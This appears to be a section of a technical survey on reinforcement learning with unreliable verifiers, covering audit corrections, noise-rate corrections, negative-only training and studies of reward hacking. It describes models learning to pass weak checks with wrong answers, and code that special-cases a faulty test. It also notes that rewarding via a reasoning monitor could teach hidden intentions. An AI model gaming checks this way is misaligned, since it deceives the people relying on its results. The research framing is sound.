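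The divisor task shows why the training record alone can't reveal whether accepted outputs are wrong. Suppose one person wants the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, and another wants any positive number of the form 212·z1 + 159·z2, together with its coefficients. Both use the verifier that checks only that the number is positive and the equation holds. With the same random choices, their training runs are identical. The second person's accepted outputs are all correct, but most of the first person's may be wrong. A test that uses only the training record must therefore flag both runs or neither.

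By the same argument, no method can guarantee, without outside information, that it will make wrong accepted outputs rarer without making correct ones rarer, whatever the true task is. Some other task swaps the two groups while leaving the record unchanged, so the same update would have to make a group rarer under one task but not under the other. More samples from the same verifier do not help. A penalty for drifting from the starting policy limits how far the probability of wrong outputs can move, but does not determine whether it rises or falls.

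These proofs rule out a guarantee that holds for every possible task, but a monitor can succeed when it uses knowledge the verifier lacks. For example, anyone who knows what a divisor is can divide 159 by 106 and find the error.

### What happened with a verifier that checked only two digits

Moya and colleagues tested their theory on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, using a task with a known right answer. Each prompt gives six digits and a rule for replacing each one with two digits. If the rule turns 1 into 21 and 2 into 12, the input 121122 becomes 211221211212. A correct answer must have all twelve digits right, but the verifier checks only the last two.

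Every prompt contains a hint whose last two digits are correct but whose first ten digits contain an error. Copying the hint therefore gives a wrong answer that always passes the verifier. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers that the verifier would reject. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using GRPO for 20 rounds with 16 outputs each.

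In some runs, they also *audited* accepted outputs, revealing whether the whole answer was correct. They used the results to estimate which parameter changes would make accepted errors more likely, and moved the parameters the other way. Their main version, *projected audit correction*, first removes the part of this change that would also affect the acceptance rate. The table gives averages over five runs on new prompts.

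| Training | Accepted | Correct | Wrong but accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, projected correction, every accepted output audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO, projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| GRPO, correction without projection, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |

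Plain GRPO almost eliminated correct answers, but someone watching only the acceptance rate would have judged it a success. The same thing happened with a second starting mixture, where correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5%.

The recovery with full auditing is not very surprising, because auditing every accepted output gives training the same information as a perfect verifier. The result with partial auditing is more useful, because those runs lost only two points of accuracy with about 72 audits each, compared with 293 for full auditing. The projection sped up learning but did not improve the final result. With full auditing, correctness after five rounds was 85% with the projection and 66% without it.

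The experiment shows that this failure can happen quickly, but not how often it happens in practice. The researchers put the shortcut in every prompt and trained the model to use it beforehand. Most of the accepted errors probably came from copying the hint, so a few dozen audits were enough to find the pattern. A verifier with many unrelated gaps would probably require more audits.

A simpler use of audits is to estimate w, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. If a person checks 100 randomly chosen accepted outputs and finds no errors, w is below about 3% with 95% confidence. The check needs to be repeated during training because w can change from round to round.

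### Correcting for known error rates

Cai and colleagues treat false acceptances and false rejections as random noise with separate rates, f and r. Their *backward correction* replaces the verdict V with

(V − f) / (1 − f − r).

Suppose the verifier accepts 10% of wrong outputs (f) and rejects 20% of correct ones (r). The correction then gives an accepted output a reward of about 1.29 and a rejected one −0.14. The average reward is 1 for correct outputs and 0 for wrong ones, which matches the true rewards. The correction requires knowing both rates, and the rewards become extreme when f + r is close to 1.

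The *forward correction* needs only r, the rate at which the verifier rejects correct outputs. It multiplies the gradient of an accepted output's log probability by r and that of a rejected output by r − 1. For example, if the verifier rejects 20% of correct outputs and accepts 10% of wrong ones, the multipliers are 0.2 and −0.8. The average multiplier is then 0 for a correct output and −0.7 for a wrong one. Correct outputs therefore contribute nothing to the update on average, while wrong outputs are made less likely. The average update has the same direction as it would if training rewarded the correct outputs.

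However, random noise of this kind does not change the average direction of a plain policy gradient. The expected verdict is f for a wrong output and f + (1 − f − r) for a correct one. The constant f cancels out, as any baseline does, and leaves the true gradient multiplied by 1 − f − r, so learning is slower and noisier. The unchanged direction agrees with the earlier example, in which random errors disappeared over several rounds.

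The corrections still made a large difference in experiments with GRPO. In one test, Cai and colleagues added artificial errors to the verdicts used to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The false acceptance rate was 20%, and the false rejection rate was 5% or 45% depending on the answer's format. Training on the uncorrected verdicts lowered average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 20.3% to 17.6%. Training with the backward correction raised it instead to 31.2%, and training with the forward correction raised it to 31.9%.

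Part of this gain may come from a difference in how the methods scale their updates. GRPO normally scales rewards within each group, which would cancel the backward correction completely, so Cai and colleagues skip this step in the corrected runs but not in the uncorrected ones.

In another test, with real verifiers, a rule-based checker graded the answers, and a small language model rechecked a sample of those it rejected to give a running estimate of r. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the forward correction raised average accuracy to 43.1%, from 41.1% with the rule-based checker alone. Using the language model as the only judge gave 29.6%. On Llama-3.2-3B, training with that judge lowered accuracy from 12.6% before training to 8.7%.

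These results provide little evidence about a verifier with an exploitable gap. The test with real verifiers corrected only for false rejections. In the artificial test, a scrambling function determined which outputs received a wrong verdict, so the policy had no simple pattern like (1, 0) to learn. When there is such a pattern, f rises as the policy learns to use it, so any fixed estimate of f becomes out of date. Xu and colleagues raise this objection and add that measuring the rates requires the true answers, which may not be available.

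### Learning only from rejections

Many verifiers are unreliable only when they accept an output. For example, a program that passes three tests may still be wrong, whereas failing any valid test proves that it is. Xu and colleagues therefore propose Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO), which reverses filtered fine-tuning by making rejected outputs less likely and never training the policy to imitate accepted ones.

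Lowering an output's probability doesn't teach the model what to produce instead, so NOPO limits its updates in two ways. First, it multiplies each group's update by the share of outputs that passed. If 4 out of 16 passed, the update is at a quarter of full strength, and if none passed, there is no update. NOPO therefore cannot start learning when the verifier accepts nothing. Second, it pushes an output down less strongly once training has made that output rare. In a version with the simplest loss setting, an output at a tenth of its original probability is pushed down about 18% as strongly as it would be at its original probability.

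The table shows how often Qwen3-4B produced at least one truly correct program after training on verdicts from the public tests.

| Problems and training | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, before training | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| CodeContests, GRPO | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| CodeContests, NOPO | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |
| LiveCodeBench, before training | 26.0% | 34.4% | 42.3% |
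| LiveCodeBench, GRPO | 29.4% | 36.2% | 41.7% |
| LiveCodeBench, NOPO | 25.3% | 39.6% | 50.9% |

GRPO was clearly better than NOPO for a single attempt, even though about a fifth of the accepted programs on CodeContests were wrong at the start. Evidently, a moderate share of wrong programs among those accepted did not prevent useful learning. NOPO was better with many attempts, and its gains carried over to other problems. After training with NOPO on CodeContests, the model solved an average of 29.5% of problems from three other collections within 16 attempts, compared with 23.3% after training with GRPO and 23.7% before training.

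A high score with 512 attempts is hard to use here because someone has to pick out the correct program, and the available verifier accepts many wrong ones. NOPO would be more useful as a first phase, followed by training with a better verifier that could reinforce the rare correct outputs.

NOPO also depends on the verifier to reject a reasonable number of wrong outputs. On OlympiadBench, where the model checked its own work and caught only about one error in ten, GRPO scored slightly higher than NOPO for the 8-billion-parameter model. The proof by Moya and colleagues also applies to NOPO, because it learns only from the verifier's verdicts. With the weakened divisor verifier, NOPO would never directly reward 212 with (1, 0), but it would not lower that output's probability either.

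### Right answers with bad reasoning

A checker that compares only final answers can also accept correct answers reached through invalid reasoning. The formula for w covers this case if c is the chance of valid reasoning and f is the chance that invalid reasoning still reaches the right answer. If a policy reasons correctly on 10% of multiple-choice questions and guesses among four options on the rest, about 69% of its accepted outputs will contain invalid reasoning, even though every accepted answer is right.

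The full divisor verifier limits the damage because it checks the coefficients as well as the divisor, but it does not check the intermediate steps in an annotated output. If the policy writes a wrong remainder and still ends with valid coefficients, the verifier accepts the output and the policy trains on the wrong remainder. This could make more of the policy's later proofs invalid, but the verifier would still reject those.

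In other settings, the reasoning can change what the model does later. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o-mini on programming problems whose prompts included test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by treating the wrong case specially, and they counted this as a *hack*.

The experiment had four steps:

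1. They told the model to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing the wrong one. It wrote hacks 28% of the time.
2. They sampled ten outputs per problem and kept only honest solutions. A language model judged the outputs, and a manual check removed two or three hacks that it had missed. This left 146 examples.
3. They fine-tuned the model on these examples without the instruction that encouraged hacking.
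4. They measured how often the trained model hacked on new problems of the same kind.

Azarbal and colleagues trained a model only on examples that ended in an honest solution, yet it hacked more often than the original. When they kept the instruction in the training prompts, hacking fell. The honest examples still contained traces of the instruction. The reasoning mentioned the tests in 50% of them, included an intention to pass the tests in 32%, and identified a test as wrong in 20%. Azarbal and colleagues conclude that training reinforced this way of thinking along with the honest answers.

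When other OpenAI models were trained on the same examples, hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often to begin with. In every model, removing the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it. The effect therefore does not depend entirely on a model learning from its own outputs.

The post also reports that training on honest examples without the instruction produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on hacks. A reader objected that the comparison is uneven, because the ordinary training kept the instruction in its prompts and could have taught the model to hack only when told to. Azarbal and colleagues also did not train a model on the final programs without the reasoning, which would show more directly whether the reasoning caused the effect. They confirmed the result only in this setting and a multiple-choice version of it, and they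 do not think it explains why the most advanced models hack today.

The finding matters for expert iteration because some methods for starting a stalled run change the prompt in the same way. STaR, for example, includes the correct answer in the prompt when the model writes its reasoning, then removes it before training. If the model wrote the reasoning to justify a known answer, it may learn to reason that way even when the prompt doesn't include the answer.

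One possible remedy is to filter the reasoning as well as the answer. In the discussion below the post, Azarbal guessed, without measuring it, that choosing examples that do not mention the tests might reduce the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models. Using a monitor of the model's reasoning as a reward could teach the model to hide its intentions instead of changing them.

Azarbal and other researchers propose another remedy, called *recontextualization*. The model generates outputs under a prompt that discourages bad behaviour, then trains on them under a more permissive prompt. The aim is for the model to behave well even when the prompt allows bad behaviour.

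A fair test of such a remedy must measure ability as well as cheating, because a model that learns nothing won't learn shortcuts either. *Steering RL Training* compares several interventions in an environment with a deliberate loophole, and uses a model trained without the loophole as the standard. If an intervention succeeds, the resulting model should cheat no more than that one and perform at least as well.
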